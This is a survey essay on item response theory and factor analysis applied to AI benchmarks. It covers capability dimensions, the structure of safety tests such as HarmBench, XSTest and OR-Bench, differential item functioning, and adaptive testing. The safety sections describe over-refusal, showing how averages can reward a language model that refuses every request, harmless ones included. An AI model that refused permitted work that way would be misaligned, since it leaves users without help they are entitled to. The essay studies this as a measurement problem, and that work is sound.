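Paquin and Jain's other main evidence is about what makes questions hard. They measured nine features of each question's text and tested whether the same features make questions hard in both groups. Questions with more names of people, places and organisations were harder in STEM but not elsewhere. This was the only one of the nine differences to pass the strictest test, and the joint test of all nine was marginal (p = 0.06). Even a clear result would show only that different features make questions hard in the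 two groups, and Paquin and Jain accept that this doesn't prove the agents' abilities are separate.

### Four axes for AI systems and people

A single dimension describes capabilities much less well when people are included. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, and science and engineering graduates score 98%. On GPQA Diamond, highly educated people from other fields score 22%, slightly below random guessing, while specialists score 81%. Many language models do well on GPQA but badly on ARC-AGI. No single index can rank these models below most people on ARC-AGI and above non-specialists on GPQA, for the same reason that no Rasch model could fit agents A and B.

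A 2026 Bayesian extension of the index therefore gives each test-taker four abilities. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average individuals to committees of experts. The model is a compensatory MIRT with positive loadings and a fixed guessing floor for each benchmark. Its developers also tried a noncompensatory version, which didn't converge, and an intermediate one, which predicted worse.

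Only 6% of the table contains scores, about six per test-taker, which is very little for estimating four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit settled on two different sets of axes. The developers therefore added two priors:

- A strict ordering of the human groups. For example, experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee at least as good as its members.
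- A mild expectation that each release in a family of language models improves on the previous one, by more if more time has passed. The data can overrule this.

The ordering of people alone still left two sets of axes, but with both priors all the runs found the same set. The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely:

| Axis | Defining benchmarks | Best AI systems compared with people, August 2026 |
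|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA science subsets, WMDP biology and chemistry, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, ARC (AI2) | Unknown |

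The names of these axes overstate what the data show. Even AI systems from 2023 rank above human experts on the science axis, which probably reflects the value of broad recall on these tests more than the ability to do research. The Legacy QA axis may be partly a product of missing data. Nobody has tested the newest AI systems on its main benchmarks, so their positions on this axis depend largely on the model's assumption that they improved on their predecessors.

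The developers compared the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each score from all the others. The table gives the log-likelihood of the left-out scores relative to the final model, with standard errors:

| Model | Relative log-likelihood | Do the runs agree on the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 ± 33 | Yes |
| Three axes, both priors | −191 ± 14 | No |
| Four axes, no priors | −107 ± 18 | No |
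| Four axes, ordering of people only | −109 ± 17 | No |
| Four axes, both priors | 0 | Yes |

Four axes predict far better than one, and most of the gain comes from the extra axes rather than the priors. This is strong evidence against a single scale for people and AI systems together, but weaker evidence against one for AI systems alone, because the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would remain without the human scores.

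Even the final model has more than one solution. Six of its ten runs reached one solution and four reached another. Both use the same axes and fit the scores equally well, but they place the human groups and 18 small or older language models differently. In the solution from the other four runs, the human groups are on average 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.71 units higher on Fluid Intelligence.

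The main comparisons with people depend on which of the two solutions is used. In the six-run solution, the best AI systems have probably passed average people on Fluid Intelligence, but in the other they haven't. The six-run solution predicts that AI systems will overtake committees of experts on Agentic Capabilities by mid-2027, while the other predicts that they will soon pass every human group. More human scores on agent tasks would help most in resolving these differences, since the model has only a handful.

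### Why studies find different numbers of dimensions

Studies of language models disagreed from the start. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found a single general factor. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method based on capabilities defined in advance, attributes the disagreement to the changing population of AI systems and to sets of benchmarks that are too narrow.

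Factor analysis detects only abilities that differ between agents, so its results can change with the population. If every agent in a study can write grammatical English, or none can, grammar won't appear as a factor, however many items require it. A factor can therefore disappear when a new generation of AI systems masters a skill, or appear when one developer begins training for it. Adding people to the table had a similar effect because visual puzzles separate people from many AI systems.

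The choice of tests matters for the same reason. PCA can't reveal a vision factor in a set with only one vision benchmark, because there is no second vision test to compare it with. Adding five more vision benchmarks could make the same differences between models appear as a large component. Including safety tests, which may measure something other than reasoning, can also change the number of components.

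Gaps in the table make weak factors harder to find. To see that some agents are better at coding and others at puzzles, an analyst needs agents that have attempted both. If 6% of the cells contained scores and the gaps were random, only about one agent in 280 would have scores on both benchmarks in a given pair. Real gaps aren't random, since developers tend to test related agents on the same benchmarks, but many pairs of benchmarks still have few or no agents in common. Gaps make the general factor less difficult to find than weak factors because every score carries some information about it.

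Language models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, although the ADeLe Team argues that these two claims are inconsistent. A count of factors covers only the differences that several tests share and that are large enough to detect, so a model can be unusually weak on one benchmark without adding a factor. The team's objection is still a fair warning against reading a count from 20 or 40 benchmarks as the number of abilities that AI systems have.

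### One factor and one ability

A general factor is a pattern in the scores that several causes could produce. Krakauer describes a long dispute in psychology between those who see g as a real mental capacity and those who see it as a statistical summary. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that tests would correlate without a general ability if each test drew on many small skills and shared some of them with the other tests.

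Benchmark scores can correlate strongly even without a general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark depends equally on a random 80 of them. Two benchmarks then share 64 skills on average and correlate at about 64/80 = 0.8. With five such benchmarks, the first component captures 84% of the variation, which is close to Krakauer's results for language models. Skills could also correlate because they help each other develop, as reading helps someone learn history.

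AI systems have a further possible cause, because their developers choose what to improve. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds:

- In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many different tasks. A developer that raises it makes the AI system better at everything.
- In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want all of them, so developers work on them all at once.

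Benchmark scores would look much the same whether AI systems had one general ability or several separate abilities that improved together. A company with more money, data and computing power could improve coding, maths and science at once, even if progress in one didn't carry over to the others. Removing the effect of release date, as Krakauer did, doesn't rule this out, because companies with very different budgets release AI systems in the same month.

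There are historical examples of both. AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else, whereas early large language models learned to predict text and then beat specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its language models exceptional at advanced maths.

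Another possible test is to find an unusual task that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what developers have trained for. Training experiments would be more direct. If an agent trained only on coding also improved at maths and visual puzzles, that would be evidence of something shared, which correlations among finished products can't provide.

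The index can be useful whether or not AI capabilities are one-dimensional, as long as developers keep improving them all together. It would be less reliable for a system trained mainly for one purpose. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, and it now also publishes separate versions for software engineering and maths.

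## Do safety tests measure one trait?

Safety tests measure more than one trait. Studies that allow for several dimensions find at least two in the results, and some of the tests mostly measure reasoning or knowledge. Researchers are less certain how many traits there are and what to call them.

An agent passes a safety test by behaving as the designers wanted, whereas it passes a skill test by getting the right answer. One safety item may require it to refuse to write a phishing email, while another requires it to answer a harmless question that sounds dangerous. "Ability" on such items is therefore a tendency, and a stronger tendency isn't always better.

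### Safety and general reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies MIRT to the results of 100 open-weight language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Ai2 uses six of these benchmarks to test general reasoning and ten to test safety. The MIRT model received only the results, not this grouping, but its two main dimensions largely matched the grouping. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

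The table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with the two dimensions. Lower values on Ai2's safety dimension mean safer. Because the sign of a latent trait is arbitrary, the last column reverses the signs so that higher values mean safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | 0.41 |
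| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ is classed as a safety benchmark, but its scores correlate with reasoning ability almost as strongly as those of some reasoning benchmarks. One of its questions, about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias, but an agent also has to keep track of who did what and notice what the text doesn't say. Ai2 concludes that a low score may partly reflect poor reasoning. That seems right, although the correlation could also arise if the developers of stronger language models do more to reduce bias.

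WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm. A correct answer counts against the agent, so language models that know more get lower scores. An agent that guessed at random on four-option questions would be scored as safe 75% of the time. Refusals also count as safe, so if they affected scores much, WMDP scores should correlate positively with the safety dimension. They don't, which suggests that the scores depend mainly on what the models know.

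BBQ and WMDP scores correlate with the same dimension at 0.85 and −0.89, so they must correlate with each other at about −0.5 or lower. In a safety average that includes both, the two scores will partly cancel out.

Some benchmarks also mix different kinds of items. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 items, 250 are harmless prompts that test for excessive refusal. The harmful prompts correlate with the safety dimension and the harmless ones with reasoning. In HarmBench, direct requests for harm and requests that come with background material both correlate with safety. Requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", correlate with safety much less.

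The fitted model predicted 79% of held-out results correctly, compared with 70% for a method that assigns each language model the same chance of success on every question in a benchmark. That method ignores question difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that the second dimension helps. The benchmark average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking language models on held-out questions.

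Ai2 warns that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions, and that the language models it studied all date from March 2025 or earlier. The "safety" dimension is also narrower than its name suggests, because the benchmarks that define it mostly test whether an agent refuses harmful requests.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for separate traits within safety. Their eight benchmarks had 5,255 items. They removed items that every language model passed, items that every language model failed, and items without usable answers, which left 5,067. They fitted a 2PL to each benchmark, which gave each language model eight ability estimates. They then applied factor analysis to the estimates for the 134 language models with complete results.

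One factor explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all contain harmful requests, are at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether agents repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.
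- **Contextual harm.** This factor combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they provide much the same information. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). Language models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too. Refusal strictness correlates with contextual harm at 0.65 but is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

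The average correlation across all eight benchmarks is 0.10, compared with a median of 0.73 for Epoch AI's capability benchmarks. The two figures come from different kinds of correlation and different language models, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. A single scale is therefore much less suitable for these safety tests than for capability tests.

The evidence for the third factor is weaker than for the second. One measure of fit reached its conventional threshold of 0.95 only with three factors (0.97, compared with 0.88 for two), but another did not reach its threshold with any number of factors. Two of the three factors are based on only two benchmarks each, so adding or removing one benchmark could change them.

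Fitting a separate 2PL to each benchmark also assumes that each benchmark measures one trait. To check whether this affected the result, the researchers fitted exploratory MIRT models directly to the items and tested them on language models that they had left out:

| Abilities | Held-out log-likelihood | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 |
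| 4 | −257,724 | 2,285 |

The second ability improves the log-likelihood by about 0.022 per result. In Paquin and Jain's audit of MMLU, separating science and technology from the other subjects improved it by about 0.0003 per result. The extra dimension clearly matters more here, although the comparison is rough because the two studies held out data differently.

Even with one ability, the item-level model put the refusal benchmarks and OR-Bench-Hard at opposite ends, with an average loading of 0.92 for HarmBench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. The OR-Bench-Hard loadings are negative because its items reward the opposite behaviour to the refusal benchmarks, not because its answer keys are wrong.

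### Averages that reward refusing everything

Suppose a safety score is the average of six benchmarks, five with harmful requests and one with harmless requests. The suite of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues has the same mix, apart from TruthfulQA and Health-ORSC. One agent refuses everything, and another usually tells the two kinds of request apart:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average of six benchmarks |
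|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Usually tells them apart | 80% | 90% | 82% |

The agent that refuses everything gets the higher score, although it is useless. If the two kinds of request had equal weight, it would score 50% and the other agent 85%. As with coding tasks and visual puzzles, the ranking depends on the mix of items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that the direction of the scores also affects how many items a test needs. They averaged scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and tried to reproduce the resulting ranking from 25 items, which gave a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that refusing raised the score on all three.

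But an agent can get a perfect score on the reversed average by refusing everything. The reversed average is easier to estimate because the language models differ more in strictness than in their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If standardised scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones correlate at −0.7, their difference (strictness) accounts for 85% of their variation and their sum (telling the requests apart) for 15%. The sum is closer to what most users want, so it may be the better score to report even though it needs more items.

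The researchers recommend reporting the traits separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. They also built a 25-item test for each factor and tried it on new language models. Together the three tests use less than 2% of the items:

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
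| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing the items helped most in ranking language models by truthfulness and made almost no difference for contextual harm. The researchers also used improbable response patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, to flag language models whose behaviour had changed.

### An audit of HarmBench

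In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether even one safety benchmark measures a single trait. They used published results from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages several safety benchmarks. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure the tendency to refuse harmful requests, but language models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of them. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, separated the models well enough to analyse.

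*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis, seems more favourable to a single scale. The researchers fitted a one-dimensional 2PL to each of six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. The estimated abilities gave almost the same ranking of language models as the average scores, and each item's predicted pass rate was close to the actual one. But both checks can succeed when a benchmark mixes several traits, because neither takes into account which items each agent passes. The researchers acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since an agent can resist direct requests for harm and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in its input.

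Stewart and colleagues ran the stricter test. They had 81 language models and 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models graded each response, and it counted as a pass only if both gave it the top score. The researchers hid a random 20% of the results, fitted models with different numbers of abilities to the rest, and repeated this for five random splits:

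| Model | Log loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One ability, 2PL | 0.470 |
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One ability, 3PL | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, exploratory 2PL | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three abilities, one per type of request, Rasch | 0.263 |
| Three abilities, one per type of request, 2PL | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one per subject, 2PL | 0.255 |

The one-dimensional 2PL is a misleading baseline. It includes the Rasch model as a special case, so its much higher loss than the Rasch model's probably reflects a problem with the fit rather than a property of HarmBench. The one-dimensional 3PL is a fairer baseline. Compared with it, the 2PL with three abilities, one per type of request, had a log loss 0.064 lower and did better in all five splits.

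The exploratory models did worse than the models with fixed groups, probably because they have many more loadings to estimate from only 81 language models. With three abilities, the exploratory model has 2,631 parameters, compared with 1,039 for the one with fixed groups.

Copyright accounts for much of the separation. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but copyright ability correlates with these two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a language model memorised in training. An agent that can't recall a song's lyrics passes without refusing anything. This explanation is plausible, and Ai2 also found that the copyright items behaved differently with a different set of language models.

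After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, a model with separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still had a slightly lower loss than a model with one ability (0.278 compared with 0.293). The one-ability model was again the one-dimensional 2PL, which had done badly on the full benchmark, so a comparison with the Rasch model would be more convincing. The audit therefore gives good evidence that the copyright items measure a separate trait, but weaker evidence for a split among the other items.

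### Differential item functioning

The audit also tested HarmBench for differential item functioning (DIF) between language models from different developers. An item shows DIF if agents with the same ability but from different groups pass it at different rates. For example, a maths question about cricket may be harder for students who don't know the game than for equally able students who do. A difference in the groups' average scores isn't in itself DIF, because one group may have more able agents.

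A one-dimensional model can show differential item functioning (DIF) when a benchmark measures several abilities. Suppose one developer's agents are good at coding, another's are good at visual puzzles, and the model gives them all the same overall ability on a benchmark balanced between the two. The first developer's agents will do better than that estimate predicts on every coding task, and the second's will do better on every puzzle, so every item shows DIF. Estimating coding and puzzle ability separately removes the DIF, because the difference between the developers now appears in their agents' estimated abilities.

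Stewart and colleagues compared 21 language models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which sorts agents into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band. The method then combines the bands into one odds ratio for the item:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

In band s, A and B are the first group's passes and failures, C and D are the second group's, and N is the total number of agents. Suppose each group has ten agents in each of two bands. In the lower band, six of the first group and three of the second pass an item. In the upper band, nine and seven pass. The ratio is (42/20 + 27/20) / (12/20 + 7/20), or about 3.6, so the first group's odds of passing are about 3.6 times those of equally able agents in the second group. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

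Some ratios will be far from 1 by chance, so the researchers simulated 5,000 matrices without DIF to set two cutoffs. The lenient cutoff should flag about 5% of items by chance, and the strict one should rarely produce even one false flag in a set of items.

| How the agents were matched | Strict flags | Lenient flags |
|---|---|---|
| One ability for all 398 items | 13 | 94 |
| A separate ability for each type of request | 1 | 50 |

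Stewart and colleagues emphasise that the strict flags fall from 13 to one, as they would if the tests measured several dimensions. But the lenient flags fall only to 50, when chance would produce about 20, so some developer differences may remain within each type of request. The simulations also left out the similarity between language models from the same developer, so the cutoffs may be too low.

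The researchers also caution that the separate abilities may absorb a real difference between developers, because those abilities come from the same items that the test examines. The fall in flags therefore doesn't show that the two developers' language models behave alike.

Closed language models averaged 78% and open-weight models 51%, but no item got a strict flag for that comparison. Closed and open-weight models of similar ability passed the items at broadly similar rates.

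### Why the numbers of dimensions differ

| Study | Language models | Data | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 reasoning and safety benchmarks | 2 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | At least 2, probably 3 |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | HarmBench | More than 1 |

These results are compatible because the studies look at different levels of detail. When a study includes reasoning benchmarks, the largest differences are between reasoning and refusal. Differences among safety tests are easier to see without those benchmarks, and differences among types of request are easier to see within a single benchmark. For example, HarmBench's 100 copyright items are a quarter of the data in the audit but would be only about 0.3% of the questions in BenchMIRT.

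The traits a study can identify also depend on its test items. Ai2's analysis could hardly have found a separate truthfulness dimension, because none of its 16 benchmarks is a dedicated test of truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had no general reasoning benchmarks, so they couldn't check whether their truthfulness factor partly measures reasoning, as BBQ turned out to do. Their version of HarmBench also had only 296 items, apparently because it left out the copyright requests.

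Stewart and colleagues set the number of abilities in advance, at three and at seven, to match HarmBench's own categories. The exploratory fits did about equally well with any number from two to ten, so we can reject a single ability based on the audit, but we can't tell how many there are.

### What the factors should be called

The name a researcher gives a factor affects how people use its scores. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Validity* notes that people report a benchmark score because they expect it to apply beyond the particular items. People are likely to draw much broader conclusions from a score called "safety" than from one called "refuses requests like those in HarmBench".

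Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarise the loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs (in psychometrics, the attributes that tests are meant to measure). In their summary of the study, they say they "eyeballed" the names carefully but that these could use more validation.

The caution is justified. AdvBench helps define the "contextual harm" factor, although the researchers classify it as a test of refusing harmful requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which searches a response for set phrases. If some language models refuse in words that the search misses, their scores could fall on both benchmarks, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The name "truthfulness" is also doubtful for a factor that includes Do-Not-Answer.

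Paquin and Jain object that the dimensions of an exploratory model are not a hypothesis that the data could reject. If the groups of items are fixed in advance, as in the HarmBench audit, the data can reject the grouping. But a grouping that predicts well can still have the wrong name, as Stewart and colleagues note about their own split between direct and contextual requests.

Psychologists check whether a test measures the trait it is named for by comparing its scores with those of other tests. Tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks and records what each benchmark's designers say it measures. SORRY-Bench's designers name "safety refusal", and OR-Bench's name "over-refusal". Despite the different names,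 the strong negative correlation between SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard suggests that both largely measure how readily a language model refuses. BBQ is supposed to measure bias, but its scores agree closely with those of reasoning tests.

Correlations alone can't show what a factor is. Stewart and colleagues use a stricter definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A researcher could test "refusal strictness" by training a language model to refuse more readily and checking whether its scores on all the benchmarks that define the factor change in the expected directions. The researcher could also check whether the factor predicts refusals in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that reproducing a benchmark's scores with fewer items doesn't show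 that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

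## Do extra dimensions predict new results better?

Extra dimensions help most in predicting an agent's scores on benchmarks it hasn't taken, provided it has answered enough questions of different kinds. They add little within a single benchmark of knowledge or reasoning, and they can make predictions worse when an agent has answered only a few questions. Predicting new results is a fair test of an added dimension because extra parameters always improve the fit to old ones.

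### Four prediction tasks

| Task | What the analyst already has | Can plain IRT do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in the matrix | Other results for both the agent and the item | Yes |
| Predict a new agent from a few answers | Item parameters from earlier agents | Yes |
| Predict results on a new item | The agents' abilities | No |
| Predict results on a new benchmark | The agents' abilities | No |

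Plain IRT estimates an item's parameters only from results, so it treats all new items alike. To distinguish them, it needs features such as their text or skill labels, or results from a few agents whose abilities have already been estimated. Even with the text, predictions can fail badly, as JE-IRT's did on some benchmarks left out of its training.

A benchmark can also be new for one agent when other agents have already been tested on it. Its item parameters are then known, so this is a harder version of the new-agent task. Most of the evidence on "unseen" benchmarks comes from this case.

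The more strongly two abilities correlate, the less a model can gain by estimating them separately. Suppose an agent's coding ability is 1.39, where 0 is average, and coding and puzzle ability have the same spread. A one-ability model gives the agent an 80% chance on a puzzle of average difficulty. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5 across agents, the best guess for its puzzle ability is 0.69, which gives a 67% chance. At a correlation of 0.965, which Paquin and Jain found between science and non-science subjects in MMLU, the chance is 79%, so the second ability is hardly worth estimating.

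### Filling gaps in the matrix

Estimating separate abilities clearly improved predictions of held-out results on HarmBench and in the four-axis model of people and AI systems, but barely improved them on MMLU.

Languages are another possible source of extra dimensions. *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) fits an item response model to the results of 25 language models on MMLU-Pro-X, a version of MMLU-Pro in 29 languages. Each language model has an overall ability and an adjustment for each language. Each item has an overall difficulty and its own language adjustments, since a translation can make a question harder. On unobserved results, the item response model's log loss was 11% to 16% lower than that of the best method based on average accuracies.

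The gain is useful, but the comparison with simple averages doesn't show how much of it comes from the extra abilities. A one-dimensional IRT model would have been a better baseline, because it would also have beaten simple averages if item difficulties mattered. The difficulty adjustments were also valuable because they pointed to possible translation errors in all 28 languages other than English.

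*The Masked Advantage* (2026) also gives each language model a separate ability in each language, but it makes the stronger assumption that translation leaves an item's difficulty unchanged. The difference in log-odds between two versions of an item then equals the difference between the two abilities. This makes the statistical model easy to interpret, but bad translations into a language would make language models look weak in it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which had about 100 language models per benchmark, found that discriminations, at least, carry over poorly between languages.

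### Fisher information and adaptive testing

To predict a new agent from a few answers, the analyst first has to decide which questions to ask. In the 2PL, the Fisher information from one result is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P(1-P)$$

where P is the agent's chance of passing. Information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. An item is most informative when P is 50%, because the result is then hardest to guess in advance.

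Consider an ordinary item with a = 1 and b = 0, and a steep, hard item with a = 2 and b = 2:

| Agent's ability | Ordinary item | Steep, hard item |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 4 × 0.018 × 0.982 = 0.07 |
| θ = 2 | 1 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.11 | 4 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1.00 |

The average agent should get the ordinary item, even though the other item has twice the discrimination. For the stronger agent, one result on the more discriminating item gives more information than nine results on the ordinary one.

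Adaptive testing applies this rule repeatedly. The software starts with an item of average difficulty, estimates the agent's ability from the result, and picks the remaining item that is most informative at that estimate. It repeats this until it reaches its item limit. Spagliardi and colleagues use this procedure to shorten safety tests. The final score has to be the estimated ability rather than the pass rate, because agents given well-matched items will all pass about half of them.

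The possible reduction in the number of questions depends on how poorly the original items match the agent's ability. If all discriminations are 1, an item two logits from the agent's ability gives 0.105 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly matched item. A test of such items would need about 2.4 times as many questions for the same precision. Larger reductions require items even further from the agent's ability or differences in discrimination, which are hard to estimate.

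### Fluid Benchmarking

tinyBenchmarks and metabench, both from 2024, used IRT to shorten benchmarks but gave every language model the same questions. tinyBenchmarks grouped questions with similar patterns of results and kept representatives of each group, while metabench selected questions by Fisher information.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, made the selection adaptive. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models, and then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during their training. Training is a good test case because the easy questions that suit a model at the start provide almost no information about it by the end.

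They compared their method with earlier short tests of the same length. "Rank error" is the gap between a language model's predicted rank and its actual rank on another benchmark of the same skill. "Fluctuation" measures how much the score jumps between successive training points. Lower is better for both. The method in the first row, anchor points, also selects representatives of groups of items.

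| Earlier test | Items per benchmark | Rank error: earlier, Fluid | Fluctuation: earlier, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 10 | 20.0, 10.1 | 28.3, 10.7 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8, 8.7 | 30.5, 6.1 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7, 8.6 | 17.9, 5.5 |

Fluid Benchmarking's ranking was hardly better than metabench's, but its scores were much steadier. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' explanation that IRT improves the ranking and adaptive selection reduces the fluctuation. On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking beat random selection on both measures with one fiftieth of the items. It also tends to avoid items with wrong answer keys, because these usually have low discriminations. Ai2's *Fluid language model benchmarking* reports 99% fewer mislabelled items than in ordinary tests of 100 MMLU questions.

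In the team's early experiments, estimating one ability per benchmark worked better than using multidimensional models or a single ability for all six benchmarks. The per-benchmark model is arguably a six-dimensional model whose loadings the analyst fixed in advance, so the result is stronger evidence against learning loadings from 102 language models than against using separate abilities. In the HarmBench audit, fixed groups of items also predicted better than learned loadings.

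### Choosing items when there are several abilities

With several abilities, the information from a result is a matrix instead of a number:

$$I = P(1-P)\,a\,a^{\top}$$

Here a is the item's list of loadings. The diagonal entries of the matrix show how much we learn about each ability from the result, and the off-diagonal entries show how far the two abilities remain mixed together. Adding up the diagonal gives each item a single score, but choosing the item with the highest score can waste questions.

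Suppose an agent has answered many coding questions and few puzzles, so the variance of its ability estimate is 0.25 for coding and 1 for puzzles. The next item could be a coding task with a loading of 1.5 or a puzzle with a loading of 1, and the agent has a 50% chance of solving either. The coding task provides more information, 0.56 compared with 0.25. But the puzzle reduces variance more, lowering it from 1 to 0.80 for puzzles, while the coding task lowers it from 0.25 to 0.22 for coding.

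The puzzle is therefore the better choice for an analyst who wants to measure both abilities. If the analyst only wants to predict coding scores, and the two abilities are unrelated, the coding task is better. An analyst can account for this by using a criterion called V-optimality, which means choosing the item that most reduces the uncertainty of the predictions on the target benchmarks.

### Predicting 112 other benchmarks

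Krumdick and colleagues ran the largest test of whether extra dimensions help. They collected results from 65 language models, each of which attempted all 109,564 items in 163 tasks from 27 datasets. They used parallel analysis to choose the number of abilities in their multidimensional model, which had one general ability and two others.

In each of 20 random splits, the researchers estimated the item parameters from 55 language models and treated the other ten as new. Each new model answered selected items from up to 16 tasks, and they predicted its average score on 112 other tasks. With V-optimal selection, the mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 answers and below 6 after 128.

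Some of that error is unavoidable because the researchers measured each actual score on 128 held-out items. For a pass rate between 70% and 80%, chance alone moves such a score by about 3 points on average. The error in predicting the underlying pass rate is therefore probably closer to 5 points than 6.

The multidimensional model's advantage over a one-dimensional 2PL grew with the number of answers. With 16 answers, the two models did about equally well overall, though the multidimensional model was better on MATH and the 2PL was better on SQuAD, a reading test. With 128 answers, the multidimensional model had a lower error on every task and for nearly every language model, with Microsoft's phi-4 an exception. Its advantage also grew when the answers came from more tasks, which makes sense because an agent's maths ability is hard to estimate from reading questions alone.

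There was little to gain when the answers and the predictions came from the same benchmark, as these errors in percentage points show:

| Method | 2 answers | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, adjusted towards earlier agents' scores | 15.2 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Linear regression | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Rasch model | 11.8 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 2PL, Fisher selection | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
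| Multidimensional IRT, V-optimal selection | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

With 128 answers, all three IRT models have an error close to what chance alone would cause. The extra abilities reduce the error by 0.4 points with two answers and slightly increase it with 16.

The best number of abilities also depended on the amount of data. In a standard MIRT model, two abilities worked well with few tasks and answers but poorly with many, and using more abilities then worked better. An ordinary three-ability model often predicted worse than the 2PL when answers were scarce. The version with a general ability closed that gap, because its predictions can rely on the general ability until there is enough data to estimate the others.

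Krumdick and colleagues also accounted for the cost of each item. For GPT-4o, a question about errors in tables from BIG-Bench Extra Hard costs about 60 times as much to run as an MMLU question about world religions. They therefore divided each item's expected benefit by the average number of tokens (pieces of text) that earlier language models had needed for it. With this change, getting the error below 7 points took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Choosing the cheapest items worked much worse, because many of them provided little information about ability.

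### Abilities and model size

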